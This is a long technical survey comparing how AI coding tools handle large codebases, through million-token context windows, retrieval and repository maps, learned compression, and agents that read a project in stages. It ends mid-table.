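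*Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) groups similar keys into clusters and has each query score the clusters first. At ten million tokens, one layer of GLM-5.3-Flash processed input 22.7 times as fast and generated text 4.6 times as fast as with its original sparse attention. In a Qwen model, the speedups over full attention were 72.4 and 42.5 times. Accuracy stayed similar across a variety of tasks.

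Such shortcuts add a new way to miss a token. The summary of a large file may barely reflect a one-line comment, and a query that skips the summary also skips the comment. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures this loss using recall, the share of tokens chosen by DeepSeek's exhaustive scoring that a faster method also finds.

Subquadratic makes a stronger claim for its own method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA). It says that the computation for both selection and attention grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so the computation per token is the same at any length. If so, the selector cannot examine more candidates per token at four million tokens than at 100,000, and must rule out a growing share of the text without examining it. Ramirez and colleagues state that the mechanism is outside the scope of their report, so researchers outside the company can time SSA but cannot check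 how the algorithm does this.

The company's published comparison with DeepSeek is also less informative than it looks, because it gives only an upper limit on SSA's advantage. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that, if both select the same number of tokens, a DeepSeek layer needs 17 times as much arithmetic as an SSA layer at a million tokens and 191 times as much at 12 million. But at every length, their figure for SSA equals the arithmetic needed to read the selected tokens, with nothing added for choosing them.

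Timings give better support. With a million tokens on an H100, one SSA layer took just under a second, while FlashAttention-2 took 54 seconds. The same report gives a 64.5-fold reduction in arithmetic at that length, but only an eightfold reduction at 128,000 tokens. Subquadratic's May 2026 article gives the speed-up at a million tokens as 56.2 times in one place and 52.2 times in another. Appen's *Technical Benchmark Brief* presents an outside test of the attention code, with profiler data and measured operation counts, but the test used a model that preceded Subquadratic's current one.

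### Three models for large codebases

Magic announced LTM-2-mini in August 2024 with a window of 100 million tokens, which it said was about ten million lines of code. The usual test of long windows at the time was to find an odd sentence hidden in a long text. Magic objected that a model could spot the sentence because it looked out of place, so it devised a test called HashHop. HashHop fills the window with shuffled pairs of random character strings, which cannot be compressed and none of which stands out. The model has to follow a chain from one string to the next, much as a programmer traces a variable through several assignments.

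A version of the model that Magic had trained on such strings made no errors up to 32 million tokens, on chains of up to six steps. It scored 95% at 50 million tokens and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. When it had to jump two steps without writing down the one in between, it scored 80% at the full length, and it did worse with three or more steps. Magic estimated that the mechanism uses a thousandth of the compute per generated token that Llama 3.1 405B's attention does, and that its cache takes up a small fraction of one H100's memory. That implies fewer than 800 bytes per token of context, against Llama's 516,096. Magic did not explain the algorithm in its post.

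Magic offered little evidence on actual programming. It trained a separate prototype to edit code and showed two examples. In one, the model built a calculator using an interface framework supplied only in its context. In the other, it added a password-strength meter to Documenso, an open-source project, without human help. Magic acknowledged that the prototype, several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, did not yet write code well enough. The company was training a larger LTM-2 at the time. LLM Reference, a directory of models, lists LTM-2-mini as a research prototype that Magic never released, either as an online service or as a download. All the results are Magic's own, although anyone can run HashHop on other models.

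Mirendil announced Fern 0.1 in October 2026, with a window of ten million tokens. 杨 reports that the company equates this to 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines. That is about 20 tokens per line, twice Magic's rate, and at that rate LTM-2-mini would hold five million lines. Mirendil says Fern can take in a codebase the size of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for training large models, or several days of an agent's work, without splitting either. Fern has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. Mirendil checked Fern's basic long-context ability on RULER, a set of 13 tasks in which a model has to find, count and connect items in a long text, and said it would publish full results later.

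In November, Mirendil (2026) reported that one researcher working with AI agents had trained the underlying model from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computation. Outsiders could not yet test the result, because Fern was still "coming soon" as of November 13, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

Developers can already use SubQ Savant, which Subquadratic released on December 2, 2026, with a window of four million tokens. The company had announced 12 million in May, but Whedon told Dotson that customers should first get used to the smaller size. In a simple test at 12 million tokens, the June model had to return a single hidden identifier. It found 49 of 50 while comparing only 0.13% of all token pairs. Ramirez and colleagues mention numerical problems above roughly eight million tokens.

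Subquadratic measured Savant's speed and most of its scores itself. At four million tokens, it counts 575 times less arithmetic per attention layer than with full attention. Savant starts to answer after 10 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with four million. Four times the input thus takes 4.4 times as long, which fits the claim of linear growth. If quadratic attention dominated the reading time, the factor would be closer to 16. On RULER at four million tokens, Savant scores 92.6%, and on LongBench V2, a test of understanding texts of up to two million tokens, 68%. The company lists no scores for other models on these two tests. It does list them for the following ones:

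| Test | SubQ Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gemini Hydrogen | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR, reasoning across documents | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering by agents | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | – | 66.6 |
| Fin-RATE, financial analysis | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 90.5 |

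Only DeepSWE tests programming, and on it Savant is level with GPT-6 Luna and behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, both of which have a quarter of its window. The scores show that a cheap sparse model can be a competent programmer, but they are not evidence that the extra three million tokens helped. Subquadratic's product page, *Efficiency is Intelligence*, illustrates the model with a short program that sends it an entire repository and the question "Where is auth handled?" A programmer could probably answer that with a text search for words like `login`. A better demonstration would be a change that depends on all forty callers of a function.

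The company itself found that long-context scores can mislead. In May it presented its score on MRCR v2, a test of combining scattered evidence, as the clearest sign that its model could use a long input. In the June report, Ramirez and colleagues wrote that the versions with the best MRCR scores were not consistently the best at reasoning about whole repositories, and that raising the score sometimes made the model worse. They came to trust RULER more because its results better matched their informal checks.

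### Projects that are still too large

Even these windows do not hold the largest projects. At 10 to 25 tokens per line, Savant's window of four million tokens holds 160,000 to 400,000 lines. Cheng and colleagues counted the lines of ten popular projects in 2021. Of these, d3 and Vue would fit in Savant's window, while Deno and React would fit only at 10 tokens per line. A window of 100 million tokens would hold all ten except Linux at 10 tokens per line, and all except Linux and Kubernetes at 25.

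One reply is that windows will keep growing. Millidge expects tree-structured selection to make windows of hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens possible, which would be enough for Linux. At Savant's reported speed, and if the time stayed proportional to the length, reading Linux once would take between 40 and 100 minutes. That might be acceptable if a team could store the result and reuse it for many questions. Memory would be harder to provide. At 98 kilobytes per token, the figure for the smaller Qwen model described earlier, the cache for Linux would need at least 20 terabytes. Sparse attention that keeps every key doesn't shrink the cache, so windows of that size probably also need strong compression of the kind Magic reported.

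Ramirez and colleagues make a more modest claim. They accept that retrieval remains the right tool for collections larger than any plausible window and for information that changes faster than anyone can update the prompt. Their claim covers material with clear limits that fits in the window, where splitting it up would only save space. Most of the Apache libraries that Ibrahimzada measured and most of the projects in the Java study are of that kind. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a longer window still helps when the whole is too large, because a search tool can then pass on more and larger pieces.

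### Where the long training texts come from

A model learns to connect distant parts of a text by training on long texts, and few projects are long enough. Filling a single million-token sequence would take almost 60 average projects from the Java dataset. Large projects are much rarer, and a developer who needs a trillion tokens in sequences of that length needs a million sequences.

Subquadratic fills the gap by packing, which means joining shorter documents end to end up to the target length. Its training mixture combines these with naturally long material (books, long documents and whole repositories), and the company lets the model attend across the joins. This provides enough long sequences, but a model can learn little from two unrelated documents except to ignore the irrelevant one. Real long-range dependencies have to come from the naturally long material. Ramirez and colleagues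 suggest that code is especially useful there because it contains so many references from one place to another, and they found that it also improved retrieval from texts other than code.

Models may also work on inputs longer than any they trained on. SubQ-1.1-Small did most of its long-context training at a million tokens and none above two million, yet it found the hidden identifier at 12 million. If that held for harder tasks, developers would not need training texts as long as the largest projects. So far the evidence covers only retrieving one item, in 50 trials at each length, and tracing a change through a codebase is much harder.

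Mirendil's experience suggests that a model can learn to predict code well from public data. According to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026), the company trained the model behind Fern on GitHub, web pages and other natural public data, without any synthetic text. On seven repositories that it had not trained on, the model predicted code better on average than several larger open models, and only Kimi K3 did better. That result covers only the base model's ability to predict code, and Mirendil has not yet published tests of how well Fern connects code across ten million tokens.

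## The view that a selection or a compressed version of the project is enough

People who favor selection argue that a window large enough for the whole project would mostly hold code that the task does not need. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023), a post about an open-source programming assistant, gives the example of changing a class, `Foo`, to send its messages to the project's logging system, `BarLog`, instead of printing them. The model needs all of `Foo`'s code to make this edit, but only enough information about `BarLog` to call the right methods.

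Aider's *FAQ* warns users against adding every file to the conversation, because irrelevant files distract the model, make its edits less reliable and raise the cost. This advice is based on experience, without measurements. Eghbali estimated the cost in 2024. At $0.50 per 100,000 tokens, one request containing an average project from that sample would have cost about $2.40.

It is also easier to select relevant parts from code than from prose. An import names what it refers to, and a compiler has to find the definition of a name before compiling a call to it, so other tools can follow the same links. In 2022, Karmakar and colleagues found selection promising but were less sure of models built for long inputs, which could still struggle with very long sequences.

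### Searching by similarity

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, describe the basic procedure. To complete single lines of Python, they used these steps:

1. Split every file into overlapping pieces of 20 lines, each starting 10 lines after the previous one.
2. Index each piece by storing the set of different tokens in it.
3. Match the pieces against the last 20 lines before the cursor. The score is the Jaccard index, the number of tokens that both sets contain divided by the number that occur in either.
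4. Insert up to ten of the best pieces above the unfinished code, with their file paths and with the most similar piece last.

In the invoicing example, the unfinished line was `invoice.setAmountDue(calculator.` and the missing method was in `PriceCalculator.java`. If the query is that line alone, `PriceCalculator.java` scores zero because it contains none of the line's three words (`calculator` and `PriceCalculator` count as different words).

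The iterative form of the method deals with this by having the model draft a completion first. Suppose it completes the line with `calculateTotal(order)`. That method doesn't exist, but the draft adds the word `order` to the query, and `order` occurs in the pricing class. The query now has five different words and the class, without its comments, has ten. They share one word out of 14, a score of 0.07. Many other files in a shop's code will also contain `order`, but the right one may now be retrieved. Zhang and colleagues built their second query from the last ten lines of existing code and the first ten lines of the draft.

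GPT-3.5-Turbo exactly reproduced 40.6% of 1,600 lines from eight projects when it had only the current file, 55.3% after one search of the project, and 57.0% after three rounds. Searching with the true answer instead of the model's draft, which no real tool could do, raised the figure to 57.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from the first search, and better drafts could have added less than a percentage point.

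Eghbali's tool, De-Hallucinator, also searches with a draft, but it looks for definitions instead of similar passages. In its main example, the model has to sort documents by their relevance to a keyword and invents an attribute called `score`. Searching with the unfinished code returns a function that the code already uses, while searching with the draft returns `relevance(document, keyword)`, the function needed for the sorting. The tool compares embeddings, vectors that a model computes to be similar for code with similar meanings, so a match doesn't require shared words. Across four code models, the completions contained 24 to 61% more of the correct uses of project functions and classes than completions made without any search.

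### Following imports, calls and types

Code that resembles the unfinished passage may be a good pattern to copy, but it isn't necessarily code that the new line has to call. *TypeScript Repository Indexing for Code Agent Retrieval* (Pu, Li and Chen, 2026) therefore uses a graph of the project. Its parser for ABCoder, an open-source indexing tool, loads the project into the TypeScript compiler and records every function, type and variable with its source text. It then traces each name to its original definition and stores the link in both directions, so a tool can start from one function and collect everything that function uses and everything that uses it. Separate links connect an interface (a list of methods that a class must provide) to the classes that implement it.

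One of their examples shows why exact links matter. The file `service.ts` imports a class called `Repo` from `index.ts`, which re-exports it from a third file, where it is named `UserRepo`. A text search for `UserRepo` would miss `service.ts`, but the compiler follows the import and the re-export to the original class.

Such a graph also answers part of the objection by Ramirez and colleagues, who described a function with forty callers. A tool can find all forty by following the function's incoming links one step, and can find the tests that exercise it indirectly by following them a few steps further. But the graph doesn't contain the architectural rules that nobody wrote down. Pu and colleagues tested the parser's accuracy and speed, but not whether it helps models write better code.

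The graph doesn't show which neighbours are important, either. A common helper function can have thousands of callers, too many to include.

### The repository map

Aider ranks a project's code by apparent relevance and, with each request, sends an outline of the top-ranked files and definitions. This repository map has a default budget of about 1,000 tokens. OpenOxide's *Repo Mapping* explains Aider's code, and Docs.rs' *repo-mapper 0.0.1*, a specification for a rewritten version, lists the exact rules.

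Aider first parses every file to find the names it defines and the names it uses. If file A uses a name that file B defines, Aider draws a link from A to B. The link's weight starts at 1 and changes as follows:

| Condition | Change in weight |
|---|---|
| The user mentioned the name | × 10 |
| The name has at least eight characters and visible parts, like `rateForCountry` | × 10 |
| The name starts with an underscore, a sign of private code | × 0.1 |
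| More than five files define the name | × 0.1 |
| File A is in the conversation | × 50 |
| File A uses the name n times | × √n |

Aider then runs PageRank, an algorithm that originally ranked web pages. It imagines a reader who moves from file to file at random. With a probability of 85%, the reader follows a link from the current file, and heavier links are proportionally more likely. Otherwise the reader starts again at a file in the conversation, as also happens after a file with no links. A file's rank is the share of time the reader spends there:

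rank(B) = restarts at B + 0.85 × Σ rank(A) × weight(A→B) / total weight of A's links

A reduced version of the online shop has five files. The programmer is editing `InvoiceService`, which is in the conversation.

| Link | Name and number of uses | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| InvoiceService → PriceCalculator | `PriceCalculator`, 1 | 10 × 50 = 500 |
| InvoiceService → Order | `prices`, 4 | 50 × √4 = 100 |
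| PriceCalculator → TaxRates | `rateForCountry`, 1 | 10 |
| PriceCalculator → Order | `prices`, 1 | 1 |
| SalesReport → Order | `prices`, 1 | 1 |

(Aider also adds links from a file to itself for names that nothing uses. The example leaves them out.)

Let r be the rank of `InvoiceService`. Five sixths of its link weight leads to `PriceCalculator`, which gets 0.85 × 5/6 × r = 0.708r. Ten elevenths of `PriceCalculator`'s link weight leads to `TaxRates`, which gets 0.85 × 10/11 × 0.708r = 0.547r. `Order` gets a total of 0.196r from `InvoiceService` and `PriceCalculator`. `SalesReport` gets nothing, because no link leads to it. The ranks must add up to one, so 2.452r = 1 and r is 0.408.

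| File | Rank |
|---|---|
| InvoiceService | 0.408 |
| PriceCalculator | 0.289 |
| TaxRates | 0.223 |
| Order | 0.080 |
| SalesReport | 0 |

Finally, Aider divides each file's rank among the names it uses, in proportion to the link weights. `PriceCalculator` scores 0.408 × 5/6 = 0.34, `rateForCountry` 0.26 and `prices` 0.09. The map therefore lists the pricing class first and the tax rates second, although the file being edited never mentions tax rates. `Order` comes last even though three files use it.

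The factor of 50 has no effect in this example, although OpenOxide calls it the most influential rule, because PageRank divides each weight by the total for the same file and the factor multiplies both. Files near the edited one rank highly because the reader always restarts there. In the full program, the factor only makes a file's links to itself less important.

The ranking can also undervalue code that the task requires. The invoice needs the method `gross`, but nothing calls it yet, so it has no score in the example and would have a very low one in Aider. If the map is short of space, it could show the class without the method.

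At the default budget, Aider first tries a map of the 40 best names, estimating about 25 tokens for each, and then adds or removes names until the map is within 15% of the budget. The Apache libraries that Ibrahimzada measured have about 3,000 methods each, so a map of 40 names would show roughly one in 75 methods.

Aider also matches names without checking which definition a call refers to. If two classes each define `net`, a call to either creates links to both. ミツモア (2024), the engineering blog of a Japanese company, describes a modified version that takes definitions from the files the current code imports. This is more precise, but the tool must then match each import to a file, which the blog calls tricky.

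### Signatures in place of bodies

Aider's map saves space by showing signatures, which give a function's name, parameters and result type, without the code inside. A full version of the pricing class shows how much this saves:

```java
public class PriceCalculator {
    private final TaxRates rates;
    public PriceCalculator(TaxRates rates) { this.rates = rates; }
    /** Price of the goods, before tax. */
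    public Money net(Order order) {
        Money sum = Money.ZERO;
        for (Money price : order.prices()) {
            sum = sum.plus(price);
        }
        return sum;
    }
    /** What the customer owes. */
    public Money gross(Order order, Country destination) {
        Money net = net(order);
        BigDecimal rate = rates.rateForCountry(destination);
        return net.plus(net.times(rate));
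    }
}
```

Without the comments, a Java parser finds 108 tokens in it. The signatures have 26, less than a quarter:

```java
public class PriceCalculator
public PriceCalculator(TaxRates rates)
public Money net(Order order)
public Money gross(Order order, Country destination)
```

The text of the two comments adds 13 tokens and is probably worth including because it shows which method to call. The sample map that Aider prints has no comments, while Eghbali's tool includes a function's documentation if there is any.

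Replacing methods with their signatures saves more tokens when the methods are longer. Methods in the Apache libraries average 105 tokens, so 3,000 of them take up about 315,000. If a signature with a short comment takes 20 tokens, an outline of all 3,000 needs only 60,000 and would fit in a 200,000-token window. But the outline omits the method bodies, so for a bug inside a method, the tool has to supply the full body.

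Another way to shorten code is to delete the parts that a scoring program considers uninformative. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks*, tested several such methods, which first drop low-scoring lines or functions and then individual tokens. Once the text was 7 to 12 times shorter, models wrote functions about as badly as they did with no project code. An outline can be several times shorter than the code and still contain every name and parameter a caller needs, while the random-looking fragments these methods leave may omit some of them.

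### Learned compression

A model can also learn to compress a project into a form that people cannot read. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues built an early example, a project-level encoder that helps a model describe functions in words. According to Karmakar and colleagues, it used functions from up to ten files per project. Later methods take in far more text.

Feng and colleagues trained compressors that turn project code into a small number of vectors, which a model takes as input in place of the code. On Python completion, the model's BLEU score was up to 28.3% higher with the best compressor's vectors, at a quarter of the original length, than with the full code. BLEU measures overlap with a reference answer and doesn't test whether the code works. Feng and colleagues conclude that the vectors filter out noise. But they trained the compressors on more than 10,000 examples from the same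 benchmark, apparently without giving the full-context model similar training. On writing functions, the vectors still beat the full code at a 128th of its length, which is too short to hold many details of a project. Much of the advantage therefore probably comes from training on the task.

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) compresses the key-value cache instead. The method starts with a cache for only the first few hundred or thousand tokens of a text. The model then writes questions and answers about short chunks of the text. Training adjusts the numbers in the small cache, but not the model, until the model predicts the same next words without the chunk in its window as it does with it. Training the cache just to reproduce the text worked badly, because the model could recite the text but not answer other kinds of questions about it.

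The trained caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average. They also worked for a 484,000-token textbook, almost four times the model's window. Eyuboglu and colleagues used medical records, research papers, financial reports and a grammar book, and mention codebases only as a future use. Code may be harder because the model writes the training questions from chunks of at most 4,096 tokens, so it rarely sees a function and its distant callers together.

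A third option is to store the project in the model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA, a cheaper method, keeps each weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

Here r is the narrow dimension of B and A, often 16, and α is a scaling factor. The added matrices form an adapter, which a developer can train on one project. *Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate training for each project by using a second network to generate the adapter. An embedding model turns every file into 1,024 numbers, and the average and maximum of these over all files give 2,048 numbers for the project. The second network produces the adapter from those 2,048 numbers in one step.

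Hotsko and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Python projects it had never seen. The model had to fill in the expected value in a test. One set of tasks came from a single snapshot of each project, and the other from changes throughout its history.

| Method | Exact answers, snapshot | Exact answers, history |
|---|---|---|
| No project code | 45.7% | 31.5% |
| Similarity retrieval | 47.6% | 36.8% |
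| Definitions found through imports | 49.1% | 36.5% |
| One adapter for all projects | 47.4% | 55.1% |
| Adapter generated from a snapshot | 63.8% | 55.7% |
| Adapter updated after each change | – | 60.3% |

The adapter adds nothing to the input and did much better than retrieval, at least with this small model. It probably captures habits, such as how a team writes its tests, rather than exact facts, since 2,048 numbers have to represent up to three million tokens. On the history tasks, the snapshot adapter was barely better than the shared one, which has no project-specific information. Updating the adapter after each change gained about five points, although that version also trained on almost five times as many examples. Hotsko and colleagues did not test models that read the whole project or search it themselves.

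The methods differ most in what a developer has to do after changing the code:

| Method | Keeps | Loses | Work after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity index | exact text of the passages it finds | links between passages | index the changed files again |
| Code graph | definitions and the links between them | links that exist only at run time | rebuild the graph, in under 12 minutes for 1.23 million lines |
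| Repository map | signatures of highly ranked names | bodies and little-used names | parse the changed files and rank again |
| Trained cache | answers to many kinds of question | any guarantee of exact wording | train again, for about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips |
| Adapter trained on one project | patterns in the project's code | exact details, probably | train again |
| Generated adapter | general habits of the project | exact details, probably | one small update per change |

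Pu and colleagues reported the graph timing, and Eyuboglu and colleagues reported the cache timing for a model with eight billion parameters. Eyuboglu and colleagues also joined separately trained caches without further training. If that works for code, a team could train one cache per package and replace a cache only when its package's code changes.

### When the selection misses something

Similarity search can fail when the relevant file shares no words with the query, as in the invoicing example. Embeddings and first drafts reduce the problem, but Pu and colleagues cite tests in which retrieval tools still performed poorly when few words matched. They propose following the links from the code being edited, which works only if a link exists. A rule that every price must be rounded the same way may apply to the new line even though no call or import connects the two. Someone then has to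 write the rule down where the tool will include it.

Some links are also invisible to static analysis, which examines code without running it. A Java program can assemble a class name while it runs, for example with `Class.forName("shop.pricing." + country + "Tax")`, and static analysis can't determine which class that will be. In JavaScript, many functions only become available once the program loads a module. Eghbali's tool therefore loads the modules and lists what they contain, and Kamiya recorded the functions that a program called as it ran. These methods find links that static analysis misses, but a recording covers only the parts of the program that ran. When several classes implement the same interface, a graph can at least supply all of them for the model to compare.

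An index can also be out of date. Eghbali replies that the functions a project offers its own programmers usually change slowly, so a tool can update its index in the background. But the index may still miss changes the programmer made a few minutes ago, and that code is often what matters most. Aider avoids the problem by checking when each file last changed and reparsing those that have changed. It also rereads the files in the conversation with every message.

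Written summaries and rules are harder to keep current, because nothing in a text file shows that the code it describes has changed. *Executable Code Knowledge* (Gao, 2026) attaches descriptions and tests to selected functions and stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, for each part. When a part no longer matches its fingerprint, the tool marks the description as stale. In a trial, the tool caught all 50 relevant changes and ignored all 17 unrelated ones in the same files. An ordinary rules file caught none, because it has no way to check. However, developers have to write the descriptions, and the trial covered only 17 functions in three projects. The fingerprint also covers only the function's own text. If someone changed `TaxRates`, the tool would still treat the description of `gross` as current, although rerunning its tests might reveal the problem.

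The most general reply is that the first selection doesn't have to be final. A model that sees a file name in Aider's map can ask for the file. Aider adds it only if the user agrees, then sends the original request again because, according to Aider, models often invent the contents of files they needed but didn't have. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that Aider gives the model no tools of its own, while others let it search and open files itself.

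## The view that an agent should read the project in stages

Programmers regularly change software they have never read in full. They search for the text of an error message, open the file that produces it, follow a few calls and run the tests. People who favour coding agents argue that a model can work the same way, so the size of the project matters much less. The model needs room only for the code it is working on and what it has learned so far.

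Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* argues for this approach, in which an agent keeps short references, such as file paths, and loads the contents "just in time" instead of relying on passages that a search tool picked in advance. Anthropic compares this to the way people rely on file systems and bookmarks instead of memorising everything. An agent can also learn from the references without opening the files. For example, a file called `test_utils.py` probably has a different purpose in a `tests` folder than in `src/core_logic`.

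An agent that searches the current files also has no index to go out of date, but it works more slowly than a tool with a prepared index. Anthropic adds that an agent without good tools and guidance can fill its window with dead ends. Its coding agent, Claude Code, therefore combines the two approaches by loading a file of project instructions, `CLAUDE.md`, at the start and leaving the model to find everything else.

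### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that runs it in a loop:

```text
history = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    result = run the tool call
    add result to history
```

The model writes a request such as "search for `rateForCountry`", the program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Seven of the 13 agents that Rombaut compared use a plain version of this loop as their main control structure. The largest tool set has 37 kinds of action. Every agent that lets the model act on its own can read, search, edit and run code.

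The design of those tools affects how well a model works. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need their own interface, much as programmers benefit from a good code editor. Its agent showed GPT-4 Turbo 100 lines of a file at a time and resolved 18.0% of 300 real bug reports and feature requests. The rate dropped to 12.7% when the tool showed whole files, and to 14.3% when it showed only 30 lines at a time. It dropped to 15.0% when the window kept every earlier tool result instead of the last five. Current models handle long inputs far better than GPT-4 Turbo did, so the best settings have probably changed.

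### A bug fix in a project of three million tokens

The online shop from the earlier examples shows how little an agent may need to read. Suppose the shop's code has grown to 200,000 lines, or three million tokens at 15 tokens per line. A customer buys three items at €1.99 each, plus 20% tax. The checkout charges €7.17, but the invoice shows €7.16.

The token counts below are invented. The instructions and tool descriptions are about as long as Claude Code's, and the counts leave out the model's reasoning.

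| Step | What the agent does | Tokens added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts with its instructions, tool descriptions and project notes | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | Receives the bug report | 200 | 8,200 |
| 3 | Searches for `setAmountDue` | 300 | 8,500 |
| 4 | Reads `InvoiceService.java` | 3,200 | 11,700 |
| 5 | Reads `PriceCalculator.java` | 1,400 | 13,100 |
| 6 | Searches for `rateForCountry` | 900 | 14,000 |
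| 7 | Reads part of `CheckoutService.java` | 2,600 | 16,600 |
| 8 | Searches for "rounding" | 1,100 | 17,700 |
| 9 | Reads a checkout test | 1,300 | 19,000 |
| 10 | Writes an invoice test and watches it fail | 1,100 | 20,100 |
| 11 | Changes the method `gross` | 500 | 20,600 |
| 12 | Runs all tests, and one for the sales report fails | 6,000 | 26,600 |
| 13 | Reads `SalesReport.java` and its test | 4,200 | 30,800 |
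| 14 | Removes an old correction from the report | 600 | 31,400 |
| 15 | Runs all tests again, this time printing only failures | 200 | 31,600 |
| 16 | Summarises the change | 400 | 32,000 |

At step 5, the agent learns that `gross` adds up the prices before it applies the tax. The tax on €5.97 is €1.194, which rounds to €1.19. At step 7, the agent finds that the checkout rounds the tax on each item separately, which gives three times €0.40, or €1.20. According to a comment in the test from step 9, the checkout's method is correct.

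The invoicing code has no reference to the checkout, so an agent that followed only its imports and calls would not have reached `CheckoutService`. The agent found it because both use the same tax rates. Someone had added a correction to the sales report to make it match the payments, and after the fix that correction made the report wrong. The agent had no reason to open that file until a test failed.

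In total, the agent read about 12,700 tokens of existing source code, or 0.4% of the project. Its final history would fit 30 times into a million-token window.

These proportions are realistic for an easy bug. Anthropic's interactive documentation page *コンテキストウィンドウを探索する* ("Explore the context window") simulates Claude Code fixing a login error. The window holds about 7,850 tokens before the user types anything and about 19,700 when the fix is finished. Four source files account for 6,900 of the final total.

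Harder bugs require more searching. According to studies that Rombaut summarises, finding the faulty code is the main bottleneck for agents, and they spend more effort navigating the project than writing the fix. Failed attempts took 12 to 82% more steps than successful ones. If the agent in the example had first opened 20 wrong files of 3,000 tokens each, it would have finished with 92,000 tokens. That fits easily in a window of 200,000 tokens, but a few such searches, several long test logs and a second task can fill it.

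### Making room in the window

The mildest remedy is to clear old tool results. An agent rarely needs the full output of a search it ran 40 steps ago, and it can run the search again if it does. In the example, clearing the output of the three searches and the first full test run would free 8,300 tokens, about a quarter of the total, without removing any source code. Anthropic regards this as one of the safest ways to shorten a history.

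Keeping such output out of the window in the first place is better still. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* advises developers to use the quiet setting of commands that print a lot, because the output stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. A changelog from Anthropic (2026) describes a similar change to Claude Code. Later notices about a background command now repeat only the command's start and end if it is longer than 1,000 characters.

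Tool descriptions can use even more space. Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026) puts the full descriptions from one external tool server at about 42,000 tokens, or about a fifth of a 200,000-token window. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Code loads only the names of such tools, which take 120 tokens, and fetches a full description when a task needs it.

The next step is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and continues with the summary in place of the original. Anthropic lists what Claude Code's summary keeps:

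- the user's requests
- the main technical ideas
- the files the agent read or changed, with important snippets
- errors and how the agent fixed them
- unfinished and current work

The summary leaves out full tool outputs and most of the exact code. In the simulation, which assumes a summary is 12% as long as the conversation, compaction reduces the total from about 22,200 tokens to 9,100. Most of what remains is material Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Claude Code also keeps the five files the agent opened most recently.

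Compaction has the same weakness as any selection, because the model has to decide what matters before it knows what comes next. *Anthropic's Thariq Explains How to Actually Use Claude Code's 1M Context Window* (VibecodedThis) relays an example from Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code. The agent compacts a long debugging session into a summary of the investigation. The user then asks the agent to fix another warning from the session, but the summary omits that warning.

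An agent can recover a lost file by reading it again, but it is harder to recover the reason for a decision or the fact that it already tried an approach that failed. Anthropic therefore advises developers who write their own compaction instructions to first make sure that the summary captures everything relevant, and only then to shorten it. There is no settled method, and Rombaut found seven different compaction strategies among the 13 agents.

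Some models also receive updates on how much space is left in their context window. After each tool call, Anthropic sends Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short message with the number of tokens used and remaining, so that the model can pace its work.

### Notes and subagents

Notes avoid part of the problem with summaries because the agent writes them to a file as it works. Compaction doesn't affect the file, and a later session can read it. In the shop, a useful note would be: "Tax is rounded per item, as in `CheckoutService`. The correction in `SalesReport` was removed for this reason." An agent that changes prices a month later could learn the rule without repeating the investigation.

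Anthropic illustrates the effect with a model playing the video game *Pokémon*. Over thousands of steps, the model kept maps, counts of its progress and lists of attacks that had worked. After its window was reset, it read these notes and continued plans that took hours. Like other written summaries, however, notes can become outdated, and an agent that relies on an outdated note may make a worse mistake than an agent that reads the file.

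A subagent is a separate run of the model with its own window. The main agent gives it a question, and it returns only an answer. Anthropic says a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens while exploring and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. In the simulated session, a subagent reads three sets of files with 6,100 tokens and returns 420.

This saves space in the main window but not tokens overall. The subagent in the simulation loads another 3,790 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before it opens a file, so it processes 9,890 tokens to save the main agent from reading 6,100. The main agent also can't check the answer against the code unless it opens the files itself. Subagents are therefore best for questions that require a lot of reading but have short answers, such as which parts of a project handle session timeouts.

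### Recursive language models

A coding agent still puts every file it reads into a model's window. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) goes further and describes a system that stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The system gives the model only the question and basic facts about the input, such as its length. The model then writes code to examine the variable. It can print the first few lines, search for a pattern or cut the text into pieces. It can also call another model on a piece and store the answer in a new variable.

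Suppose the question is which classes in the shop round prices themselves instead of calling a shared method. With the project in a variable called `project`, the model might write:

```python
suspects = [f for f in project if "round(" in f.text]
answers = [ask_model("Does this class round prices itself?", f.text)
           for f in suspects]
```

If 300 files contain `round(`, this makes 300 calls, one per file. The main model never has to read the files or even all the answers, because it can write another line of code to count or filter the answers. An ordinary agent would have to open the files one after another or start 300 subagents with separate requests.

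The test on code used 50 multiple-choice questions about software repositories, with inputs of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. "Summary agent" in the table means a model that reads the input in order and summarises it whenever the window fills.

| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
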